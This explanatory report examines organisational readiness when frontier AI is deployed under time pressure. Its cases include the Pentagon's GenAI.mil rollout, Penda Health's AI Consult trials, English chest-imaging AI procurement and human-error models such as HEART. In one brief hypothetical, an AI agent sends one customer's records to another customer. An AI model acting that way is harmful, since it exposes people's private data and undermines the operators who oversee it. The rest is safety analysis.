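# Organisational readiness and safe operation when frontier AI systems are deployed under time pressure

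## Why frontier AI systems reach organisations before they are prepared

Organisational readiness is an organisation's capacity to run, supervise and sustain a particular AI system at a particular scale. It has become a subject in AI safety because companies, hospitals and governments now deploy very capable AI models within weeks, and sometimes overnight, while the people supervising them need months to prepare. A model that does well in its developer's tests can still cause harm in an organisation where nobody has learned its weaknesses or is responsible for checking its output.

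A frontier AI system is a product or agent that runs on one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time, such as a chatbot that drafts letters with Google's Gemini model. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. For example, an agent can send a reply to an unhappy customer and issue the refund, while a chatbot only suggests the reply. The developer is the company that builds and releases the model, such as OpenAI for the models behind ChatGPT. The deploying organisation uses the system with its own staff, customers or patients, as a clinic does when its doctors use it to write up their appointments.

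Safe operation means running a system so that people catch its errors, limit the harm and can stop it. In the clinic, the doctor would read each note before it enters the patient's record, a second person or system would check for wrong doses before prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and someone could switch the tool off when it goes wrong and have staff type notes themselves. The developer controls the model but can do little of this, because the clinic controls who uses the tool, for what, and with which checks.

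Time pressure is a deadline, rivalry or emergency that makes delay costly to those who decide. It comes from three places, and the US military supplies a current example of each:

- Competition: in September 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament" towards China, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported.
- Orders from above: a Navy memorandum of January 2026 directed commands to move to a single AI platform by 30 April, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).
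- Emergencies: in the first two weeks of the war with Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command built about 33 applications, with 24 hours to deliver each prototype, by an official's account in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*.

These pressures differ in who can relax them. A superior can move a deadline, but no single organisation can slow its rivals. An emergency ends by itself, though what people built during it may stay. The Transportation Command official said that about half of the 33 tools remained in use. Several pressures can also act at once. In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a senior research official at the Pentagon, described a department that had lost experienced staff to a resignation programme, had extra work because of Iran, and had leaders urging everyone to use AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create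 100K agents* (2026), Glassman was praising the rollout when he said employees were "pressurized to use it".

### The GenAI.mil rollout

GenAI.mil is a platform that gives the US Defense Department's workforce access to commercial AI models. (The Trump administration has rebranded the department as the Department of War, the name used in its announcements.) The platform launched on 9 December 2025 with one product, a government version of Gemini, and the War Department (2025) announced that AI had reached every desktop in the Pentagon and in American military installations around the world. The platform handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

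Many Defense Department employees learned of the department's new AI tool from a pop-up on their screens, and some suspected a hack or a security test. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then emailed the whole department, telling every member to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). Users needed a department identity card and a connection to the unclassified network.

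Use grew very fast and then more slowly. Officials said about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before GenAI.mil launched. Less than two months after the launch, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the platform had had 1.1 million unique users. The total was 1.2 million in late April, 1.5 million in mid-June and more than 1.7 million at the end of August, out of a workforce of over three million. Most of the people who had tried the platform by late summer had therefore done so in its first eight weeks, when there was the least guidance.

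How heavily the workforce uses GenAI.mil is less certain, because officials have not consistently distinguished people who have tried the platform from those who rely on it. In June Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September the deputy undersecretary, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million of them did so nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). One day later Stanley claimed up to two million users a week, which is more than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. Mazol's figures are the most useful because they separate total users from near-daily users. By his figures, about one in six of the workforce uses the platform nearly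 every day.

Gemini was the only model family on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. In February 2026, the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced that ChatGPT would be added and tied the deal to the AI strategy officials had issued in January. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok models went live on 31 August. Anthropic's Claude, which officials had also promised at launch, was not added. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, traces its absence to a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. Officials now plan to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks too.

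The department kept some checks. Models need security testing before they join the platform, and the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency take part in it, according to a former defence official's comments to Defense One, relayed by Military Times. That testing covers whether the system protects data, but not whether a sergeant or a contracting officer knows when to distrust an answer, which depended mostly on training.

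On launch day, the department promised free training courses, and its news service pointed staff to an online training page the next morning. Nine days after the launch, however, people inside the department said in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* that the department had yet to release comprehensive guides or formal training, beyond a ban on uploading personal data. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force had decided not to use the platform until someone explained which tasks it was for.

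In the same article, a defence official described a problem that the missing training could have covered. According to the official, the Gemini product drew on stored web pages by default, and a newcomer would not know that this could be turned off or why it mattered. The official called the default "catastrophic for accuracy", whereas the department had advertised the tool's link to Google Search as a safeguard that sharply reduces invented answers. They could both be right, depending on the task. Web material helps someone who wants general background but can mislead someone who needs the exact wording of current doctrine, and users need instruction to tell these cases apart.

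By June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every thirty users, and others were on a waiting list. The ratio may exaggerate the gap, since some users will have learned from material that needs no enrolment, and Michael pointed out that many already used such tools at home. But drafting a private email is poor preparation for handling sensitive government records. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that by September the department offered live and on-demand courses for each of the three products.

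The speed had benefits, by the department's own account. It told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the platform to produce a full exercise order in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop that the model's output included points the corporal had not considered when writing procedures for the company. There is little evidence on quality. Glassman conceded that there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, judged it still unclear whether the work was any good. The service members who spoke to DefenseScoop in the first days described worries about errors but no accidents.

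### Why preparation lags

An organisation that already has computers, accounts and a network can give a hundred thousand people a new AI model in a day. Older technology took longer to install, which gave managers some time to prepare even if they hadn't planned to. Models that run on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers remove that delay, but hiring still requires defining a post, funding it and recruiting someone. Training requires somebody to write a course and employees to take time away from other work.

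The steps also depend on one another. Managers cannot write procedures until they know what people will use the system for, and instructors cannot teach procedures that do not exist. Michael said the Pentagon took these steps in the opposite order. Before the launch, "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that"; the department gave people the tool, then studied how they used it and spread the uses that worked. A reasonable argument for this approach is that nobody can list in advance all the uses of a general-purpose tool, and a planning group that tried would miss many good ones. However, the earliest users must work without the procedures that their own experience will later produce, and GenAI.mil had more than a million of these users.

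An AI tool sometimes arrives before the organisation has decided that it needs one. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found cases in which companies had offered AI products to agencies that had not specified a need for them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) also found that the four agencies it examined in depth, including the Defense Department, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, which leaves them with less to draw on when they prepare for the next one.

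Staff can create agents far faster than managers can work out how to supervise them. Glassman said in April that defence personnel had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks. By late June the War Department counted hundreds of thousands. In September Stanley said the department was now looking at how to change the way it integrates agents and maps their work. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

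The same department also uses slower methods. A Pentagon task force sends small teams to live and work with a unit, build a tool with the people who will use it, and train some of them to bring it to other units. One team built an agent in a tent with the 101st Airborne Division and cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15, its leader said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Its users know how it works because they helped make it. But this method reaches one unit at a time, which is too slow for a leader who wants three million users this year.

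The military is an extreme case in size and urgency, but businesses report a similar gap. In a Deloitte survey of more than 500 US business and IT leaders, only one in five said their organisation was prepared to redesign its processes for agents that act on their own. The survey is weak evidence for the exact share, because Deloitte sells advice on this kind of redesign and leaders' opinions of their own preparedness are a rough measure at best.

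### What preparation consists of

Five conditions make up most of what a deploying organisation has to put in place.

- Staffing means having enough people, with the right skills and enough time, to supervise the system and deal with what it gets wrong.
- Training means that users and supervisors have learned, before they depend on the system, what it does well, how it fails and what to do then.
- Role clarity means that each person knows what they decide, what they check and when they may stop the system.
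- Accountability means that a named person or body must explain outcomes and bears consequences for them.
- Maintenance is the work after launch that keeps the system fit for use, including monitoring, updates, retesting and rollback, which is a return to an earlier version.

In the first days of GenAI.mil, some soldiers raised questions about training, roles and accountability, although they did not use those terms. They asked whether they should use the platform for the worksheets that identify hazards at a rifle range, which is a matter of training and roles. They also asked who would be to blame if it introduced a mistake that nobody caught and someone got hurt, which is a matter of accountability.

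Frontier AI systems have been in wide use for only a few years, too short a time to build a deep record of serious accidents. Aviation, shipping, spaceflight, finance and health care have such a record. Organisations in these industries have long given large workforces complicated automated equipment, often under time pressure. When accidents happened, official investigators reconstructed the details, including how many people were on duty, what their training had covered, who had doubts and whether that person could halt the operation.

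The comparison has two main limits. The first is that an AI model's behaviour is harder to specify. An engineer can write down what an autopilot must do at a given height and speed and test the equipment against that description. A machine-learning system instead infers its rules from large amounts of data, as GAO explains. No one can write out the correct response to every request that three million people might type, so testers can check only a sample, and staff will meet behaviour that no test covered.

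The other difference is that the product changes after purchase. Agencies often buy AI as a service, which the vendor continuously changes, and GAO records the concern that a model's performance may degrade over time. An employee who learned to use GenAI.mil in December 2025 learned Gemini. By the following September, the same web address offered three families of models, with more features on the way. Accident investigators' findings about thin staffing and unclear authority should apply fairly well to AI because they concern people. The practice in their industries of approving equipment thoroughly once, before it enters service, applies less well, because the product tested or taught in December may no longer exist by summer.

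## What organisational readiness is and whether it changes outcomes

A judgement of readiness applies to a particular organisation, system and scope of use. The scope covers who will use the system, for which tasks and on how many cases. If any of these changes, readiness must be judged again. A clinic that can safely let its doctors draft notes with an AI model may not be ready to let the same model answer patients' questions at night, when no doctor reads the answers.

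An organisation is ready for a system at a given scope if the people it has now, with the time, money and authority they have now, can operate it safely and keep doing so after the launch team has gone. Plans do not count towards readiness, so a post that managers have approved but not filled adds nothing, and neither does a course that most users have yet to take.

### Measures with similar names

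Engineers in the US Defense Department and elsewhere rate new technology on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the finished system has worked successfully in real operations). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational setting, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also doesn't measure whether an organisation is ready to deploy the technology. A system has the same level in a hospital with a trained night shift as in one without.

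Human readiness levels rate how well a technology suits the people who will operate it. This is closer to organisational readiness, but a design that suits typical users may still be deployed on a hospital ward where nobody has used it before. Browne and Bailey make human readiness one of five criteria that a military AI system should meet before deployment, alongside alignment with commanders' intent, governance, data and evidence from testing. They define it by whether the actual users know the system's limits and have procedures for using its advice, and whether doctrine specifies when a person must step in.

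An AI maturity score rates an organisation's general ability to adopt AI, usually to help with strategy and budgets. An education ministry could score well and still have no specialist to see the children a particular screening model flags.

The health-services researcher Bryan Weiner defined readiness for change in 2009 as a shared state of mind in which an organisation's members are committed to a change and confident that together they can carry it out. Staff can be committed to using a tool but lack the means to use it safely, for example if nobody is available to check its output at weekends. A sceptical team with good checks may run the same tool safely. Commitment still matters for safe operation, because people who see no point in a check tend to skip it.

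*Shaping Safer AI Adoption* (Webb, 2026), from a project for NHS England, which runs the English health service, and the Health Foundation, a charity, divides readiness differently. Decision-making readiness is the ability to make an informed choice about whether to adopt a given tool, and implementation readiness is the ability to put the chosen tool into practice safely. When a launch date is already set, an organisation can easily overlook decision-making readiness and prepare well for a tool it should not have bought.

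### The Institutional Alignment Readiness framework

Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, turn the idea into a procedure for public bodies. They work at the Philippine education department's centre for AI research, and they call their framework Institutional Alignment Readiness. A team uses it before a wider rollout to decide whether one institution is ready for one system at one scope. It has five dimensions:

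- Institutional and operational compatibility covers a documented route to approval, a person or body with authority to decide between no launch, a pilot and a full launch, a training plan, and a fit with daily work and the calendar.
- Data ecosystem maturity means that the data represent the people the system will serve, and that the institution can collect and share enough of them.
- Human oversight capacity means qualified reviewers, clear authority to override the system, and somewhere to send the cases it flags.
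- Fiscal sustainability is a budget that outlasts the pilot, including money for maintenance and retraining the model.
- Regulatory alignment readiness covers privacy, consent, the legal basis for using the data, and a way for people to contest results.

The framework covers staffing, training, role clarity and maintenance under other names. It covers accountability less, mainly through audit trails and the right to contest a result. It also includes money, data and law, which a public school system cannot take for granted as a rich company might be able to.

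Some dimensions of readiness have to be in place before others. A school system needs a legal basis for sharing pupils' health data before it can gather a representative dataset. Its consent rules then determine which staff may see a child's score, and so who can act on it.

An assessment results in one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. Legara and colleagues also sort gaps by how a team should respond. Uncertainty about whether data sharing is legal may block deployment altogether, while having too few trained operators may only limit it to a pilot with tighter safeguards. A team can launch with smaller gaps if it tracks them. Legara and colleagues want technical staff, compliance experts, frontline operators and an outside reviewer to make the assessment before a pilot and repeat it at each later stage.

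The framework grew out of two projects in a large public school system. In the first, a computer-vision model estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that staff can refer some children for a proper examination. One school visit gave the team enough data for an early model within two months. Extending data collection to other schools took over six months more, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at many sites and work around the school calendar. GenAI.mil gained 1.5 million users in about the same time. The photo tool has since reached roughly a dozen schools, and the school system's managers are holding back a wider rollout, partly because the training data still cover too few kinds of school.

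In the second project, a model analyses children's reading aloud for signs of later learning difficulties. It replaced an earlier project, which the team dropped after finding that the necessary data did not exist. Before any broad deployment, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could see the risk scores, a comparison with existing screening, rules against stigmatising labels, a formal referral route and a plan for changes of leadership. Of these requirements, only the comparison is mainly about the model.

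The two cases are weak evidence. Both come from one school system, and Legara and colleagues derived the five dimensions from them, so the cases cannot also test those dimensions. Neither tool has reached full deployment, so there is no outcome to compare with the assessment. The cases show that missing preparation delays a careful institution, but not what happens to children when a hasty one goes ahead anyway. The framework also has no scores or thresholds, so two assessors could judge the same gap differently. Legara and colleagues acknowledge all this and ask independent teams to try the framework in other countries and sectors. But they also claim that each dimension is independently necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their view that some gaps call only for monitoring. They leave the developer's own readiness to a companion framework that nobody has written yet.

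### The same model before and after support

Ideally, a test of whether readiness changes outcomes would give the same software to organisations that had prepared differently. Most studies of hospital software cannot do this. For example, *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) studied a 21-bed intensive care unit where doctors began to enter their orders on a computer. It compared patients from the 24 months before the change with patients from the 12 months after it, and recorded how ill each patient was so that differences in severity could be taken into account. But this design cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of how the hospital introduced it, or of anything else that changed in those three years.

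Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, comes closer to a test. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and work without a doctor in the room. At the end of January 2025, Penda gave half of these officers AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient record as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a serious problem, with a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician still makes every decision. In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate. Njeri listened to the baby's heart and found signs of a defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

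Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians who were randomly assigned, within each clinic, to work with or without the tool. For clinicians without the tool, the model ran in "shadow mode", checking their notes and logging its alerts without showing them to anyone. Penda could therefore calculate a "left in red" rate for both groups: the share of visits where the model's last check on some part of the notes was still red.

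The clinicians had training before they began, but Penda did little else to encourage use in the first month. At the start, both groups left about 35 to 40% of visits in red. By the end of the month, the clinicians who could see the alerts did only slightly better than those who could not. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found that most were good, and concluded that clinicians were ignoring sound advice.

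In March they began what they called active deployment. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others. Managers showed clinicians their left-in-red rates and their rank among peers, and praised those who used the tool well. They also asked clinicians to change how they worked. Some had been writing their notes after the patient left for the pharmacy, when an alert about the prescription came too late to help much. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

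Errors also fell further. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows the reduction in errors among clinicians with AI Consult relative to those without it in the same period.

| Type of error | First month | After active support began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
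| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the second period, there was one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits. In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance.

The coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because the tool was changing as well. During the first month, Penda's engineers rewrote code that had delayed alerts and brought the average response time under three seconds. They also adjusted the model's instructions so that it stopped recommending tests the clinics could not perform. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks, and to between 4 and 7% in later weeks. Practice may also have helped. The margins of error for the two periods overlap for all four kinds of error, so the ratings alone are weak evidence that the second period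 was better. The change in the left-in-red rate is stronger evidence because it is large and the comparison group did not share it. Penda's effort as a whole very probably made the tool more useful, but nobody knows how much of that came from coaching.

Getting ready also meant fixing the software. Penda's pre-launch testing had missed the slow responses, and staff found them only by watching clinicians work at every clinic. Finding problems this way carries a risk because the tool is already in use with patients. Early in the first month, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and later died. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible and Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements. A young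 adult with chest pain also died, in the group without the tool, after the model had logged red alerts in shadow mode. Reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if a clinician had seen the alerts and followed them.

OpenAI paid for the study and several of its employees co-wrote it, which is a reason to look for other evidence. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed within days and reports a randomised trial in the same network with nearly the same tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool,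 but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures can differ in direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it.

The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, although independent physicians again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better. It was designed for a tool that would halve treatment failures and was too small to detect a much smaller effect. A co-author told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

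The most useful part of the trial for understanding readiness is a review of 1,000 red alerts. Expert physicians rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but this would do little for patients if their clinicians did not act on it.

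Neither study varied the amount of support at random, so neither shows how much difference support makes. It is also unclear how well the tool would work outside Penda, which had used electronic records since 2017, had experience with simpler automated reminders, and had run an earlier version of AI Consult for almost a year. Korom and colleagues caution that clinics with less infrastructure might struggle to repeat the results. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that weaker clinics might gain more, because Penda's care was already fairly good. Both could be true, since the clinics with the most errors to prevent may also be the least able to make the tool work.

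### How long preparation took in English hospitals

In July 2023 the English health service launched a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 hospital trusts, the local bodies that run its hospitals. The trusts bought the tools through 12 regional networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the networks, three of them closely. The programme expected contracts by November 2023 and the first clinical use in December. The three networks took much longer:

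| Network | Contract signed | AI in clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| First | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Second | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| Third | September 2024 | January 2025 |

The plan allowed about a month between contract and first use, but the first network took about six months and the second about two. Of the 66 trusts in the programme, 24 were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start.

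All ten networks bought from the same two suppliers, out of sixteen that bid, so differences between products can explain only part of the variation. Much of the work was specific to each trust. Engineers often had to connect a tool separately to each imaging system. Trusts had their own safety and privacy forms, and many would not or could not accept another trust's. Some approval committees met rarely. At one trust, the safety officer joined a longer project meeting to go through the hazard documents, and approval came sooner. Networks with a dedicated project manager moved faster than those that gave the job to clinical staff on top of their usual work. The programme was set up because radiology departments were short of staff, and that shortage also slowed it down.

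The extra months did not necessarily make the tools safer or more useful. Some of the delay came from losing bidders who disputed the decision, and a trust may learn nothing from filling in a form that a neighbouring trust has already completed. In later results from the same evaluation team, in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), more patients were followed up after the tools arrived at some trusts, and fewer at others. Outcomes were better at trusts with no serious shortage of CT scanning capacity. That fits the idea that local conditions matter, but those trusts may also be better run in other ways.

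A separate trial shows more clearly how the rest of a service can limit what a tool achieves. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested AI that moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. The median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, published by UHB, one of the hospital trusts that took part. Patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner, because the later steps took as long as before.

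Woznitza and colleagues conclude that services should not use AI to reorder this queue. That is a safer reading of the result than saying hospitals should have prepared those later steps to use the time saved, since the trial deliberately left the rest of the pathway unchanged and so offers no evidence that changing it would have helped. The tool would also have given hospitals more work, because the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed on 30% of X-rays, and experts who reviewed the disagreements found nothing that needed action in about three-quarters of them. This is a case for Webb's decision-making readiness, because a hospital first needs to find out whether a slow queue for X-ray reports is what delays its patients.

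### A prepared organisation with an unprepared unit

Is a hospital ready to use an AI tool if it has trained its radiologists well, made someone accountable for the tool and tested it on old scans, but has not trained its emergency department staff?

Staff at one of the English trusts were meant to read each scan themselves before looking at the AI's result, and to give their own reading priority. The trust wanted everyone to be trained before using the tool, but it could not set access to the imaging system for each person, so it decided to keep a training log for diagnostics staff. Those involved recognised that a log would be much harder to manage safely in emergency departments, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

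By the definition at the start of this section, the hospital is ready to use the tool in radiology but not in the emergency department. That answer only helps if the hospital can keep the tool inside radiology. Scope has to include everyone who can use the system, so if an emergency doctor can open the AI's results, the emergency department is in scope even if the project plan leaves it out.

An average would hide gaps in readiness. If 95% of a hospital's users have had training but the other 5% are the whole night shift in one department, that department has no trained users at night. Penda's results were similarly uneven among individuals. During active support, most clinicians left fewer visits in red, and the best tenth reduced their rate to zero. Among the clinicians with the highest rates, the rate rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had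 disengaged.

Still, an organisation with a weak unit can be ready if another unit can make up for the weakness. If a radiologist reviews every emergency scan within an hour, the hospital may catch a misreading before it does much harm, but by the next day the patient may already have gone home. So each unit that the system reaches must either be able to catch its own errors or pass its work, in time, to a unit that can. Where neither holds, the hospital should restrict access or wait.

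### Whether readiness assessments predict success

Even so, a questionnaire may not measure readiness. Researchers have seldom shown that organisations with high scores go on to do better, and this remains true of the newer AI frameworks. Legara and colleagues do not claim that theirs predicts outcomes. Webb describes how the team behind the NHS readiness checklist has been evaluating it through a national survey and interviews with care providers. These methods can show whether people find the checklist clear and sensible, but not whether hospitals that pass it harm fewer patients.

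Questionnaires are likely to do badly because the people filling them in may want the project to go ahead, or may be sincere but wrong. Every clinician with AI Consult who answered Penda's survey said the tool improved the quality of care, but neither study found a clear change in patient outcomes. A mandatory question can also become a formality. All the English networks had to consider equity when they chose a supplier, but interviewees told Ramsay and colleagues that this generally did not change the choice, and some called it box-ticking.

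Penda would probably have passed a readiness questionnaire in January 2025. It had trained its clinicians, tested the tool, audited an earlier version for safety and set up a system for reporting incidents. None of this revealed that alerts would arrive late in busy clinics or that clinicians would ignore many of them.

But a checklist can be worth using even if its total score predicts nothing, because it can reveal, before launch, a gap that is enough by itself to make a check fail. For example, alerts cannot help if nobody receives them, and no statistical study is needed to establish that. The objection is much stronger against adding up the answers and treating a high total as permission to launch. Assessment also delays whatever good the tool would do, so a formal readiness review has to be useful enough to warrant the delay.

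A better measure of readiness is what people do when they use the system. Penda's left-in-red rate is an example. Shadow mode provided a baseline, and within weeks the rate showed that training had not been enough. It also tracked the quality of care fairly well. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the model's final rating of the treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Error rates for diagnosis and history-taking followed the same order, but those for the choice of tests did not.

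Managers who adopt such a measure have to watch for staff who try to improve the number rather than the care. A clinician can turn a red alert green by tailoring the note to the model. The measured reduction in treatment errors from AI Consult was 13% when physicians graded the Penda notes and 19 to 22% when AI models graded them. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because the clinicians had learned to write for a model. The target also should not be zero, because experts in the later trial judged about 4% of red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

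Measuring behaviour also takes data that many organisations do not have. Penda's managers could look up the model's output and the final notes for more than 8,000 checks a day. In England, seven of the ten networks struggled to supply the figures the programme required, often because the information was held in separate systems that staff had to link by hand. The evaluators told Nuffield Trust that many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the tools' effects, and that this had apparently not affected which of them received funding.

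## How time pressure weakens safety decisions

Time pressure can fall on a project or on the person operating a system. Project managers face it when they have to meet a launch date, as Navy commands did when they had until the end of April to move to a single AI platform. An operator may instead have only seconds or minutes to act, for example when an employee notices that an AI agent is sending one customer's records to another.

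People working towards a launch date usually have days or weeks to think, and experts to consult. Their typical mistake is to settle for weaker evidence by postponing a test, accepting an unexplained fault or avoiding a question whose answer might delay the launch. An operator with seconds to act may know the right response and still miss a warning, skip a step or do what would be right in a more familiar situation. Delaying a launch gives managers time to run the postponed test, but it does little for an operator in an emergency, who needs prior practice, clear displays and an easy way to stop the system.

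Both kinds of pressure affected the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft, in June 2024. As it approached the International Space Station, five thrusters shut down and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. Controllers and the two astronauts got four of the thrusters working again and docked, according to the investigators' findings in SpaceQ (2026). In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), NASA's administrator praised how they handled those minutes, including their willingness to challenge the flight rules, but criticised managers on the ground, who had had months or years to make their decisions.

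Operators do not always recover when something goes wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave partly contradictory readings. The operators had trained for the faults they expected, which did not include this combination. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how they made important decisions while misunderstanding what was happening inside the reactor.

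### Estimating an operator's errors

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is a method that the ergonomist J. C. Williams developed in the 1980s for estimating how often people will get a task wrong. An analyst starts with a nominal error rate for that type of task and raises it for conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a multiplier, which is the most it can raise the rate. The analyst then judges what proportion of that effect applies, from 0 to 1:

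error rate = nominal error rate × product of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

Suppose an employee has to undo changes that an AI agent has made to a customer database, following a written procedure. HEART's nominal rate for restoring a system by following a procedure, with some checking, is 0.003, or 3 errors in 1,000 attempts. The multiplier is 11 for a shortage of time and 17 for an unfamiliar situation. The analyst judges that 0.4 of the time effect and 0.25 of the unfamiliarity effect apply:

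- Shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- Unfamiliarity: (17 − 1) × 0.25 + 1 = 5
- Error rate: 0.003 × 5 × 5 = 0.075

The employee would make an error about once in 13 attempts, instead of once in 333. Practice that removed the unfamiliarity would reduce the rate to about once in 67 attempts, even if time stayed as short.

The result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. A colleague who chose proportions of 0.6 and 0.4 would get 0.155, about twice as high. The formula also treats the conditions as separate, although someone who doesn't know a task needs longer to do it. An analyst can therefore easily count the same difficulty twice. With both effects at full strength, the formula gives a task with a nominal error rate of 0.02 an error probability of 3.74, but a probability can't exceed 1.

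Williams did not derive the multipliers from people supervising AI. An AI model's mistakes can be fluent and plausible, and nobody has established how much time pressure reduces a reviewer's chance of noticing them. HEART is therefore more useful here for showing how conditions can combine than for predicting an error rate.

A hurried project can create both of the conditions in the example. During the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, in 2003, seven flight controllers lacked current certification. Managers had also scheduled five of them for the next mission, and the crowded flight programme would probably have left them no time to recertify, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

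### How work drifts towards danger

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains why work tends to become less safe even when nobody decides that it should. In its model, an organisation's work has three boundaries: the point of financial failure, the most work staff will accept, and the limit of safe operation. Managers avoid financial failure by demanding efficiency, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and under both pressures these changes mostly move the work towards the safety boundary.

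Safety campaigns counter time pressure and help to keep a margin for error, but people notice deadlines more often than safety limits. A manager sees every week whether a project is late, while a safety limit may be invisible until someone crosses it.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew working patterns, each trying to save money or time in their own area. Whether any one decision was safe depended on the others, and nobody saw them all together. Something similar could happen when an organisation uses AI. One manager might give each reviewer more cases, another might let more staff use the tool, and the developer might update the model. Each change may be safe only if the other safeguards are as strong as they were before.

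The model has no units, so an organisation cannot use it to measure how near it is to the boundary. Counting broken rules doesn't measure this either. Rasmussen notes that people almost never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by obeying every rule. Operators often break rules for sensible reasons, given their workload and limited time.

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described how individuals under time pressure trade off thoroughness against efficiency. Time and attention are limited, so nobody can be as quick and as careful as possible at once. When people have to produce more, they spend less time on checks, usually for a reason that is right most of the time: the work looks fine, it has always been fine, or a colleague will check it later.

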